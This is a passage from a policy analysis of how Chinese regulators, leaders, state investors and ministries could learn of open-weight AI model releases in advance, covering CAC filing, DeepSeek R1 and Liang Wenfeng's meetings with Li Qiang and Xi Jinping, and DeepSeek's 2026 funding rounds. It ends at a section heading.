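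Webster also offers a good reason why a content regulator might tolerate the gap. Running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone who used one to spread dissent in China would have to do so on closely monitored platforms. The political risk that the filing is meant to control therefore stays fairly small even when weights are public. This reasoning applies poorly to cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the user may be in another country and doesn't need to reach a Chinese audience.

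### What officials still learn

According to the Guangzhou government's guide, a completed file covers a lab's training data, the rules for labelling that data, how the algorithm works, the company's blocked keywords and the questions it used in its own testing. Article 19 of the Interim Measures also obliges providers to cooperate with later inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give technical help. The CAC seems to stay in touch with companies after launch, Bit Wise reports, so officials should at least have a contact to ask about a lab's next model.

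Most of this is familiarity, in the sense used earlier, though it is unusually technical. The file describes the model used in a particular service, and that model may be a version or two older than the one the lab is about to publish. The file does not have to include a release date for any weights. Article 19 also requires people who take part in assessments to keep trade secrets confidential. This protects the labs, but it may make a careful official slower to tell another agency about something worrying in a file.

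The filing can also affect an open model even if no one reviews its release. Companies train their models to get through the filing, and maintaining one model for both the chatbot and the open release is cheaper than maintaining two. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into the weights. A developer in Brazil may therefore download a model that avoids certain subjects partly because its maker wanted a chatbot approved in China.

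### Whether a new version needs a new filing

DeepSeek's chatbot was among the 346 services filed by 31 March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). DeepSeek has since released several new models, and the rules do not make clear whether each needs a new review.

Article 17 mentions a procedure for modifying a filing but does not define how large a change must be to require it. The Standardization Administration's standard requires a company to repeat its safety assessment after "important" updates and record the results. This assessment is internal, as an ethics committee's approval would be, and the requirement does not give officials a chance to test the new version first.

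AppInChina, a commercial adviser, warns in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that changing a model's weights, or materially changing its safety layer, is much more likely to require a full filing than adjusting its prompts. This advice is for businesses building on a model that someone else has filed, so it may not describe how the CAC treats a well-known lab that replaces its own model.

The pace of releases is probably better evidence. Moonshot followed Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro within a few months, and Zhipu went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 between the summer and late October. If every new version needed three to six months of review before it could appear in a Chinese app, the labs would struggle to keep their apps up to date. Officials probably treat many upgrades as modifications, leave them to the labs' own assessment, or review them much faster than a first filing.

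### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The CAC has become stricter about services. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that the agency may search for public AI services that have not filed and take them down, especially those with many users or illegal content. AI companion services must now undergo a security assessment when they reach thresholds such as one million registered users, and app stores must check that services comply before listing them. Lawfare calls registration a "survival condition" for AI companies in China. That is a fair description for a company that depends on a Chinese chatbot, but a lab whose users mostly download its weights abroad could survive without offering one.

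The new national standard comes closest to addressing open weights in its section on models that run on a user's own device, such as a phone. The provider must activate the service through an official channel, include a security module that checks what the model generates, and send updates when the device is online. These requirements depend on the company still being able to reach the product, which it cannot do when someone downloads bare weights from a hosting site.

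By summer 2026, the Jamestown Foundation saw signs that Beijing was moving towards tiered rules for open-weight models, which might treat the most capable ones differently. The export controls that Beijing set out in October have almost the opposite scope to the CAC's filing. They cover the transfer of the underlying technology but not access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to ChinaTechNews.

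## DeepSeek R1 and Liang Wenfeng's meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping

Labs submit filings to regulators, who may never speak to the person who decides when to release a model's weights. China's leaders have met several of those people. The best known is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day DeepSeek released R1 and another with Xi Jinping four weeks later. R1 was already public when Liang met Xi, and probably when he met Li, though a founder could mention an unreleased model at a closed meeting like these.

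### From the preview to the market shock

R1 is a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek did not keep R1's development secret.

| Date | What happened | What outsiders could learn about R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek opens a preview of R1 on its chatbot site | Roughly how good the preview is, and that open models are "coming soon" |
| 25–26 December 2024 | V3's weights appear online, and the announcement and paper follow a day later | That R1 models already exist inside DeepSeek |
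| 20 January 2025, around noon | DeepSeek publishes R1's weights | Everything, since anyone can download it |
| 20 January 2025, afternoon | Liang speaks at Li Qiang's symposium | Nothing new |
| 27 January 2025 | Technology shares fall around the world | How much investors think it matters |
| 17 February 2025 | Liang attends Xi Jinping's symposium | Nothing new |

When DeepSeek launched the preview in November, it reported that the model did about as well as OpenAI's o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks, and that its scores rose when it reasoned for longer (DeepSeek, 2024). Anyone could try the preview. Officials therefore had two months' public notice that DeepSeek meant to publish a strong reasoning model, but they had no release date and could only guess how much the final version would improve.

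Another hint came with V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek (2024) announced it on 26 December, but the weights had appeared without documentation the day before, as Willison noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* (2024), so an official who relied on the company's announcements would have been a day late. In the V3 paper, DeepSeek said it had transferred reasoning ability to the model from the "DeepSeek-R1 series of models". A careful reader would therefore have known by late December that R1 existed in some form and was good enough to teach another model. CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, covered V3 within two days in Gong's *DeepSeek-V3 model* (2024).

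On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published R1's weights, a technical report and six smaller models, and made the finished model available on its website and API the same day (DeepSeek, 2025). Unlike with Kimi K3, the public could not test the final version before its weights were released.

The big market reaction came a week after R1's release. On Monday 27 January, with DeepSeek's app ahead of ChatGPT in the download charts, the chipmaker Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value. Technology shares worldwide lost about $1 trillion, according to *China’s DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025), a report by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia. By then, investors had had a week to read DeepSeek's report and run the model, and they had a strong financial incentive to judge it correctly. An official who had heard only that R1 was due on the 20th would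 have had much less information.

### The premier's symposium

On the afternoon of 20 January, Li Qiang chaired a symposium to hear opinions on the draft government work report, the policy statement the premier delivers to the national legislature each March. CGTN's *Chinese premier chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025) reports that government departments received the same draft for comment.

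Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that Liang had his company release R1 around noon and then left for Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing. If so, R1 was already out when Li opened the meeting. Even if the newsletter has the order wrong, officials at the meeting could have learned of the release there only a few hours beforehand.

Nine guests spoke. ChinaTalk's *China AI Policy Updates* lists Liang, an economist from Peking University, the party secretary of Zhejiang University (where Liang studied), a vice president of the state bank ICBC, two robotics specialists, the deputy director of a hospital, an expert on ancient books and an Olympic gymnast. Liang was the only one from a company that makes large language models. He can't have spoken for long, since all nine speeches and Li's reply fit into one afternoon, and most of the other guests would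 have had little use for the details of a new model.

The official account, which Geopolitechs translates, is mostly about the economy. Li called for a more active fiscal policy, looser monetary policy, higher incomes and new sources of growth from technology. The guests "shared their insights on addressing current development challenges", which could cover almost anything. The account does not mention R1, DeepSeek's plans or any AI model. At the end, Li encouraged his guests to report on social conditions and public opinion and to suggest policies, but that request does not cover release schedules.

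Official accounts of such meetings are formulaic, so the omission doesn't prove that R1 never came up. Liang may well have told the premier about the model, but he had released it a few hours earlier, and any developer could already download it.

### Whether Beijing saw it coming

Officials could still have heard about R1 some other way, though Singer and Sheehan think this unlikely. Their history of Chinese AI policy describes China's leaders as "seemingly surprised by their developers' success". The word "seemingly" is justified because the evidence is mainly what the leaders did afterwards. They invited AI founders to high-level party meetings, pushed local governments to adopt AI faster and promised new laws. Sheehan had already observed in a Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussion that month that DeepSeek's models had greatly raised the government's confidence. If leaders had already known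 how good the models were, they should have felt that confidence earlier.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* argues that the signs of DeepSeek's rise were visible beforehand. The Ministry of Science and Technology named High-Flyer Technology, a DeepSeek affiliate, a national "high-tech enterprise" in 2020 and again in 2023. The Hangzhou government gave the firm a similar title. DeepSeek's Beijing arm was also one of 30 main drafting units for a national standard on automated decisions that use personal data.

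Many other companies hold the same titles as DeepSeek. Jamestown's own figures show 8,463 high-tech enterprises in Zhejiang province in 2020 and 13,191 in 2023, and Hangzhou gave its award to 1,273 other companies. The national title makes a firm eligible for tax breaks and other support, so firms have good reason to seek it whether or not senior officials are watching them. RFA took this title as a sign of support "at the highest level", which is hard to believe when thousands of companies in one province hold it. Work on a national standard would have brought DeepSeek's staff into closer contact with officials, but the standard was about personal data. Jamestown also looked into online rumours that the Chinese Academy of Sciences stood behind DeepSeek and found nothing to confirm them.

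The invitation to Zhongnanhai is better evidence of official interest. Li's staff presumably chose the guests some days beforehand, so someone close to the premier thought well of DeepSeek before R1 came out. The company's earlier model, V3, would have been enough to earn that opinion.

Three Chinese labs besides DeepSeek announced models to rival OpenAI's o1 shortly before the Lunar New Year. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the government likely orchestrated the releases. If so, officials would have known the dates in advance and probably set them. But the holiday began at the end of January and closes most Chinese offices for about a week, so every lab had the same reason to finish beforehand. The labs were also all trying to match o1, which OpenAI had released in full in December. State coordination is possible, but the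 holiday and o1's release explain the timing well enough without it.

Most likely, some officials knew DeepSeek as a promising company, a few of those knew a reasoning model was coming, and hardly anyone expected what followed. Even someone who knew the exact release date could have been astonished by the events of January 27.

### Xi's symposium with entrepreneurs

Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing on the morning of 17 February 2025. It was the first high-level symposium on the private economy since 2018, according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years*. According to the official account, translated in Sinocism's *Xi Jinping emphasized at the private enterprise symposium* (2025), Wang Huning, the head of China's top political advisory body, presided. Li Qiang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang also attended. Xi listened to the speakers, then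 spoke himself.

Six entrepreneurs spoke:

- Ren Zhengfei of Huawei
- Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD
- Liu Yonghao of New Hope, which makes animal feed
- Yu Renrong of Will Semiconductor
- Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree
- Lei Jun of Xiaomi

Liang was in the audience at Xi's symposium. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, pointed out that the main reports by Xinhua and the state broadcaster CCTV named the speakers but not him. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account owned by CCTV's parent group, revealed his presence. Guo (2025), in *Who are the tech giants attending symposium with President Xi?*, also identified him from state television footage, along with Jack Ma of Alibaba and Pony Ma of Tencent.

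Xi's speech was about the conditions for private business. He promised that the party's policy towards it "cannot and will not change", and told officials to open markets to private firms, ease their access to loans, ensure they got paid, and stop arbitrary fines and inspections. In return, he expected entrepreneurs to be patriotic, obey the law, innovate and share their wealth. The closest he came to the subject of dangerous models was to say that companies should improve their "risk prevention mechanisms". The phrase appears in a passage on corporate governance, between points on supervising shareholders and training successors, and most listeners would have taken it to mean business risk.

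Beijing cannot have first learned of R1 at this meeting, because the model had been public for exactly four weeks. Liang could have mentioned DeepSeek's next model, but dozens of entrepreneurs were in the hall, including the founders of Alibaba and Tencent, and few people would describe an unreleased product in front of competitors. He might have spoken to someone privately, but there is no public evidence that he did.

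In profiles of the guests that CGTN published the next day, Guo described DeepSeek as a specialist in data analysis and search and called its new model "DeepSeek-1". A journalist's mistake is weak evidence of what ministers understood, but it shows that a company can be famous in Beijing while people there have only a vague idea of what it makes.

### What an audience can pass on

Most of the information at these meetings passes from leaders to founders. Leaders show which companies they favour and what they expect in return. The day after Xi's symposium, Xu Ming, the founder of the satellite company GalaxySpace, echoed the leadership's language when he told Yicai that the firm was more determined to pursue "technological innovation and self-reliance".

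Goodwill has practical value too. ChinaTalk expected Liang's invitation to help him reach investors and win government contracts, and to bring closer scrutiny. A founder may also come away with a contact, perhaps an aide he can call later. That could matter a good deal if he has a worrying model and three days to decide what to do about it.

A meeting with Li or Xi is a poor way to pass on test results. The leaders don't have the model in front of them or engineers to question the founder's account of it. A founder could mention a release date, but nothing obliges him to, and the date might change the following week. It is also a matter of luck whether a meeting falls shortly before a release, since Li holds his symposium in January because the legislature meets in March, and labs release models when they are ready.

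A meeting with Xi or Li has only one advantage over every other channel, which is the listener's power. A provincial official who hears about a model has to find someone senior enough to delay it, while Xi or Li could order the delay themselves. They would need a reason to do so, though, and the founder decides whether to give them one.

### Later guests

Li Qiang has since met other AI founders, including Yan Junjie of MiniMax, who was among nine speakers at a symposium on 19 January 2026 about that year's work report and the new five-year plan. Yan was the second representative of an AI startup to attend the premier's symposium, after Liang. Zhang, in *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, counted him as the second from any AI company, but Robin Li of Baidu, which also makes language models, had attended in January 2024.

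MiniMax had listed its shares in Hong Kong ten days earlier and earned more than 70 percent of its revenue abroad, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier*. The guests this time included Yu Xiaohui, who runs the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry that houses the ministry's AI standards committee. Yu would at least have known what to ask about a new model. But the other guests included a choreographer and a badminton champion, and the official account of the meeting is again about growth.

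Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, attended a symposium on the economy with Premier Li Qiang on 11 April 2026. Trivium China's *Li Qiang invites Moonshot AI to econ symposium* (2026) noted that senior leaders had now met nearly every major Chinese model developer, and that the official account gave few details. Li spoke about bringing AI into manufacturing, creating jobs and raising domestic demand, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Premier Li Qiang urges faster adoption of industrial AI*.

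Yang's meeting is a better test than either of Liang's, because a release seems to have followed it closely. The Chamber's report lists Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot's flagship at the time. Moonshot already had K2.6 when the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) compared DeepSeek's V4 with its rivals after V4's release on 24 April. K2.6 probably came out within weeks of the symposium, so Yang very likely knew at the meeting in Zhongnanhai that its release was close. He could have told Li, but whether he did is unknown, and neither published account suggests that Li asked.

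Moonshot's next big launch also coincided with a political event. PBS reported that Kimi K3 came out during the July 2026 AI conference in Shanghai where Xi spoke. A company that launches a model during Xi's conference has good reason to tell the organisers beforehand, if only to avoid upstaging him. The organisers would have wanted to know about the announcement, but that would not necessarily have told them what people could do with the weights ten days later.

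### Would an honoured founder ask first?

One could object that looking for rules and public evidence misses the influence of personal ties. On this view, a founder whom Xi has honoured has a great deal to lose, so he will consult officials before doing anything risky, even if no rule requires it and there is no public trace of it.

Jack Ma's presence at the February 2025 meeting was a reminder of what can happen to a founder who loses favour. Fortune (2025) noted that he had largely kept a low profile since the Ant Group affair. Singer and Sheehan think that AI companies which used to set their own policies on the safety of advanced models may now hesitate to depart from the party's unspoken wishes. They also write that some DeepSeek employees handed in their passports, reportedly because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. A cautious founder in that position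 would want to ask somebody before publishing anything new.

But he would have to see the risk himself. Suppose the founder of Heron, the invented lab, met the premier in January. In September his engineers finish Heron 4, run their usual tests and find nothing alarming, so he has no reason to call anyone and the lab releases the weights. If the model can break into hospital networks and the tests missed it, his loyalty doesn't help. He would probably have called Beijing if he had known, and the call might well have stopped the release. Voluntary consultation works best for dangers the company has already found, but one purpose of an outside review is to find the others.

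Founders may also see no risk in publishing weights as such. Xi has called for open source, so a founder eager to please him could take an open release as exactly what Xi wants. Liang was committed to open source before he received the honours. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile, quotes him calling it "a cultural practice, rather than a business practice" in an interview before R1. By May 2026 he also had a business case. He told investors at a closed-door meeting that DeepSeek prices its service to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, and that other companies hosting the same weights cannot make money at that price (李 and 温, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 2026). He said there that DeepSeek publishes weights for the sake of its vision and its commercial interest.

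After the meetings, DeepSeek released an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, in September 2025 and the full V3.2 on 1 December, as Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Debuts New AI Models to Rival Google and OpenAI* (2025) reported. There is no public sign that Liang cleared either model with officials. A discreet phone call would probably leave none, so the lack of evidence doesn't refute the idea that he consulted them, but it doesn't support it either.

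V4 is stronger evidence that Beijing knew about a model before its release. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* judged that DeepSeek, more than any other lab, had to prove that Chinese chips were good enough, and that this probably caused a failed training run and delayed V4 by months. CFR says DeepSeek optimised V4 to run on Huawei's chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction. Accepting months of delay in a tight race to suit the government shows real deference, and officials pressing DeepSeek to use particular chips would have known that a major model was coming.

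US officials assert, however, that DeepSeek still trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, which China bans. This is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's account, which contrasts DeepSeek with labs that relied on smuggled chips. If the US officials are right, Liang followed Beijing's wishes in public but quietly went against them when his engineers needed better hardware. Even if ChinaTalk is right, he deferred on industrial policy, where Beijing's wishes were well known, which is quite different from asking whether a finished model was safe to publish.

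Officials could have learned from the news when V4 was due. Liang told staff in an internal message that it would launch in late April, and CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026) reported this on 10 April, two weeks before the release.

By the autumn of 2026, Beijing was dealing with these companies more formally. Liang and Yan had both met the premier, but DeepSeek and MiniMax still went through a procedure to win state approval for global use of their models, as reported in AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026).

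## State funds as shareholders: DeepSeek's 2026 funding round

In June 2026 DeepSeek took money from outside investors for the first time, and one of them was a state fund. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had funded it for its first three years. Liang Wenfeng could meet the premier without mentioning his next model, but the law requires a company to show its shareholders certain records.

### The June round

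DeepSeek's first funding round, which closed in June, raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself, 10 billion from Tencent and 5 billion from the battery maker CATL, according to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*. The state directly invested 1 billion yuan through the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. In May, Fortune (2026) had reported that DeepSeek's first outside investment came from the Chinese government, and named the lead investor as the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state fund for the chip industry known as the Big Fund. The earlier reports greatly overstated the state's role, but they had some basis, because the AI fund, which dates from January 2025, gets nearly all of its roughly 60 billion yuan from the third phase of the Big Fund.

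Most investors put their money into a limited partnership, which then bought shares in DeepSeek. Liang manages the partnership, so he casts its votes. The investors also accepted a five-year lock-up, during which they can't sell. The national AI fund got better terms. It bought shares in its own name, kept its voting rights and has no lock-up.

Nearly everything public about the votes and the lock-up comes from one report by The Information, a US technology news site. Reuters relayed that report in *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. Company records support part of it. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) reports that DeepSeek registered two new shareholders on 14 July, the partnership with 8.52 percent and the national fund with 0.28 percent. These records confirm that the fund holds its shares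 directly, but they do not show what the shareholders agreed about voting.

The fund seems to have paid the going price. One billion yuan for 0.28 percent values DeepSeek at about 357 billion yuan, and 证券时报 estimates 320 to 350 billion from two other investors' disclosures. Whether or not the state wanted special access, the fund apparently got no discount.

The fund's vote gives it very little influence. Before the round, Liang had raised his personal stake from 1 percent to 34 percent and controlled all the votes, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. Shareholders of a Chinese limited liability company vote in proportion to their capital unless its articles of association provide otherwise. They need a tenth of the votes to demand a special meeting and more than a third to block a change to the articles. The Company Law doesn't reserve the decision to publish a model's weights for shareholders,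 so the fund probably wouldn't get to vote on a release.

A board seat would matter more, but published reports of the deal don't mention one for the fund, or a contract entitling it to more information than the law does. Either could exist, since private companies rarely publish their shareholder agreements.

### The second round

DeepSeek started talks on a second round within weeks, then suspended them in late July. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, attributed the suspension partly to Liang's frustration over online reports of what he had told investors during the first round.

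Those remarks are the best public evidence of what investors hear. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, reported that the meeting took place online, lasted four hours and was limited to two people from each institution. The newsletter also translated part of a transcript, which Liang has not confirmed. In it he talks mostly about research. He told investors that nobody had found a method that lets a model keep learning, and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. He wanted the next model to be useful to DeepSeek first, because it would then speed up work on the one after. The translated answers contain no release dates or test results. An official who read them would understand DeepSeek's strategy far better, but still wouldn't know which month to expect a release.

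The talks resumed, and by the end of October DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which also relays reporting by The Information, puts the state's share at about 27 percent, up from 2 percent in June. The state investors included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two securities firms. The national AI fund put in another 1 billion yuan.

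Company records from November list 31 new investors in a second partnership, according to *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026). China Mobile supplied 7.65 percent of the partnership's capital and China Telecom 2.87 percent. Liang owns 99 percent of the company that manages the partnership. The partnership owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), so China Mobile's indirect interest is about 1.3 percent.

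The national fund isn't among the 31, and it probably bought shares directly again. Tencent's 10 billion yuan made up 9.57 percent of the partnership, which implies the partnership raised about 104.5 billion. The remaining 1 billion of the reported total matches the amount attributed to the fund. On these figures, the fund now owns about 0.4 percent of DeepSeek. It is not public whether the new shares carry votes.

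The state's investment therefore rose from 1 billion yuan in the first round to about 28 billion in the second, while its voting power hardly changed. The investors had little leverage to ask for more. 杨 reports that some tried to negotiate through their fund managers and were told there was no room to do so, and that investors received rather little material about the company. DeepSeek vetted would-be investors and turned at least one away. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure.

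### What a shareholder may ask to see

DeepSeek's operating company is a limited liability company, so Article 57 of the Company Law governs what its shareholders can inspect. They may read and copy:

- the articles of association and the register of shareholders
- the minutes of shareholders' meetings
- the resolutions of the board of directors and the supervisory board
- the financial reports

A shareholder can also ask in writing to inspect the account books and the vouchers behind them, and must give a reason. The company may refuse if it has good grounds to suspect an improper purpose that could harm it, but it must explain the refusal within 15 days. The shareholder can then sue.

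The article covers the board's resolutions, but not the papers directors read before passing them. It also does not cover model test results, training records or release schedules.

Suppose a state fund owns 2 percent of Heron, the invented lab. On Tuesday, two days before the release of Heron 4, the fund hears a rumour and asks for the account books. Heron can reply the following week without breaking any deadline. When the fund's accountants see the books, they find a large bill for chips rented in July. They can work out that Heron trained something big that month, but not whether Heron 4 can break into a hospital network. They also look for a board resolution on the release but find none, because the founder and the engineers decided it among themselves.

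China Mobile has an even weaker legal claim, because it is a limited partner in one of DeepSeek's shareholders, not a shareholder itself. The Partnership Enterprise Law entitles a limited partner to the partnership's audited accounts, and to look at its books where the limited partner's own interests are at stake. Those books record an investment in DeepSeek, and there is no reason for them to describe a model. EMSNow reported that investors in the June round do receive privileged financial information about DeepSeek, along with priority in later rounds. Such financial terms are common in venture capital.

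A contract could give the national fund much more, such as a monthly briefing or the results of safety tests two weeks before each release. Venture investors sometimes secure a veto over the sale or licensing of a company's core technology, and publishing weights under a permissive licence might well count as licensing. But DeepSeek's investors would struggle to use such a clause, because open releases are DeepSeek's normal business and, according to Fan and Li, Liang promised in at least one investor meeting to continue them.

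A board seat would bring regular board papers and a chance to ask questions before a decision. But a director sees what management sends to the board, and a lab that publishes several models a year may not bring each one to the board. Article 181's confidentiality rule would also give a director a reason not to tell a ministry the release date.

| | National AI fund, as a direct shareholder | China Mobile, through the partnership | A state-appointed director |
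|---|---|---|---|
| When does the information arrive? | After the accounts close or the board votes | After the accounts close | Before board meetings |
| What does it contain? | Accounts and resolutions | The partnership's accounts, plus anything DeepSeek agreed to share | Budgets and plans, perhaps a launch date |
| Must the firm give it? | Yes, for those records | Only what the law or a contract provides | In practice, what management puts to the board |
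| Who receives it? | Fund managers | The company's investment staff | The director |
| Can that recipient stop the release? | No | No | Only with a majority or a veto |

Even a shareholder who was given a firm release date might not have learned much. When the national fund became a registered shareholder in mid-July, the press already expected the full version of V4 that week, as in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The official V4-Pro was still not out at the end of the month.

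### Golden shares

The state can get a board seat with a small stake. In several internet companies it has taken golden shares, which are small holdings with special rights. Its stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba are among the best documented.

In April 2021 WangTouZhongWen, a state-owned company, took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, now named Beijing Douyin Information Service. One of WangTouZhongWen's three owners is the China Internet Investment Fund, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) helped to set up. The stake came with the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and Wu Shugang, a CAC official, took the seat. The subsidiary holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. TikTok has said that Chinese law requires the arrangement for news licences in China, and that the stake gives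 the state no role in TikTok.

In January 2023, an entity under the same internet fund took 1 percent of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, an Alibaba subsidiary, and a new director joined the board. The Financial Times reported that the aim was to tighten control over content on the video site Youku and the web browser UCWeb.

Both stakes are in businesses that show news and video to Chinese users, and concern about what those users see also drives the CAC's filing of chatbots. The Qwen team works in Alibaba's cloud business, so a director in Guangzhou would have no obvious reason to see its plans. Wu was better placed to learn about AI plans, because the board of a main operating subsidiary might well discuss AI spending, but one director out of three cannot block a decision without a veto.

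The national fund's stake in DeepSeek resembles a golden share because it is tiny and has rights that no other outside investor got. But no board seat has been reported, and the seat is the most useful part of a golden share. The holder is different too. The CAC's internet fund is backed by a regulator that deals with content every day, while the national AI fund exists to finance an industry. If Beijing wanted to follow releases through ownership, it could copy the ByteDance arrangement and put an official on DeepSeek's own board. That would be a serious source of advance notice, although it would not involve testing models.

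### The other start-ups

The state owned unusually little of DeepSeek before the second round. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) used company filings as of 6 August 2026 to trace the shareholders of five Chinese model developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun, a Shanghai startup that also publishes open models.

| Company | Who controls it | State ownership |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang, with an 81.6% economic interest and nearly all the votes | 0.28%, before the second round |
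| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% | 18.1%, traced to 18 government bodies |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together hold 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, with 22.7% of shares but 72.1% of votes at listing | No figure given |
| StepFun | No current figures | Shanghai state investors, size not yet public |

The percentages are not fully comparable. Zhipu's come from its stock market prospectus, and MiniMax's cover the whole listed group. WireScreen calculated Moonshot's by tracing each investor back to its owners, and they cover only the Beijing operating company. Moonshot also has a parent company abroad, whose owners do not appear in Chinese filings.

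Moonshot has the largest state figure in the table, but it is also the hardest to see. Its Beijing company has 13 direct shareholders, none of them a government body. The state invests through funds that invest in other funds. The largest state holder is the national pension reserve, with 7.4 percent, and the smallest is a district office, with 0.1 percent. Only a direct shareholder can use Article 57. The district office would have to ask its fund manager, who would have to ask the next fund, so the request might not reach Moonshot before its next model release.

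China Mobile and state funds from Beijing and Shanghai became investors in Moonshot in May 2026, according to *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026). Meituan, a private food delivery company, led the round through its venture arm. The size of China Mobile's stake is not public. Because China Mobile has also invested in DeepSeek, each lab has a reason to be careful about what it tells China Mobile.

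Zhipu raised money from several local governments. In March 2025 alone, it raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors including state companies in Hangzhou, according to Caixin Global (2025). Investors from Zhuhai and Chengdu also joined. Local governments usually want jobs, offices and tax revenue in return. StepFun's backers include Shanghai state investors and China Life, which joined in January 2026.

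Zhipu and MiniMax have both been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026. A listing gives the public more information about a company but may give a state shareholder less advance notice of a release. If news of a model is likely to move the share price, a company that tells one investor first could breach the rules on inside information.

DeepSeek would face a similar change. It has reportedly hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, and it would first have to become a joint-stock company. A shareholder in a joint-stock company normally must have held 3 percent of the shares for at least 180 days to inspect the account books. The national fund's stake alone would be well below 3 percent. The prospectus should at least show who sits on DeepSeek's board and whether the fund still has any special rights.

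### A seat from which to watch, or an investment

One interpretation is that the state invests so that it can observe the company from the inside. Johnson (2025), in *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'*, argues that companies like DeepSeek will increasingly take on quasi-public duties in return for state support, such as sharing data and coordinating their development plans with state priorities. A company that coordinated its plans this way would presumably tell officials about its next model. The national fund's terms partly fit this view. Liang made every other investor give up their votes, and it is hard to see why he would exempt one of the smaller investors unless it was the state.

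But a vote that can't change any outcome is an odd tool for surveillance. The fund may have rules about how it can hold shares, as did the state investor that stayed out of the second round. Or both sides may have liked the signal to banks, customers and local officials that DeepSeek has Beijing's backing.

The other reading is that the state wants a financial return and a domestic AI industry that buys Chinese chips and computing power, and that it is content to let founders run their companies. More of the evidence supports this reading. The fund paid about the same price as the other investors, and state-owned companies later put in far more money on Liang's terms. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Cheng that state investors bring computing power, data and industrial connections, and cited DeepSeek's reported move to Huawei chips as an example of what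 their capital could achieve. An investor with these aims also benefits when the next model comes out on time.

The five companies' release records don't suggest that state money slows the publication of weights. If state shareholders were holding back risky releases, one might expect companies with more state money to publish more slowly. Moonshot has far more state money than DeepSeek had in July, yet it published Kimi K3's weights ten days after launch. Zhipu publishes its models too. However, five companies are too few to prove much, and release records would not reveal a shareholder who watches closely but never objects.

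A founder would probably answer a state fund's questions even if the law didn't require it. But the fund's managers would have to know when to ask. They would also have to pass the answer to an agency that could act on it, such as the CAC, and that is not part of their job.

China Mobile may learn more as a supplier than as an investor. It runs large data centres, and Wang expects its partnership with Moonshot to give the lab steadier access to computing power. If Moonshot reserved a large amount of capacity for the first week of a month, China Mobile's engineers could guess that a launch was coming, and when, before the public knew. But a lab that only uploads its weights and leaves the hosting to others would not need to reserve that capacity.

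Founders may also become more dependent on state money if Beijing restricts foreign investment in AI start-ups. A state fund could then ask for a board seat or early test results as a condition of investing in the next round. Liang had little reason to accept such terms in 2026, when investors wanted to buy more shares than he was selling.

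## Ministry talks with AI companies in 2025 and 2026

A ministry can call in an AI lab's executives whenever it likes and may be able to act on what they tell it, while a state fund's managers can ask about the lab's next model but can't delay it. After the success of R1, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Chinese chips, according to press reports. Press reports also describe talks in June and July 2026 between the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and several companies about limiting foreign access to the companies' best models, including unreleased ones.

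### Advice to DeepSeek about chips

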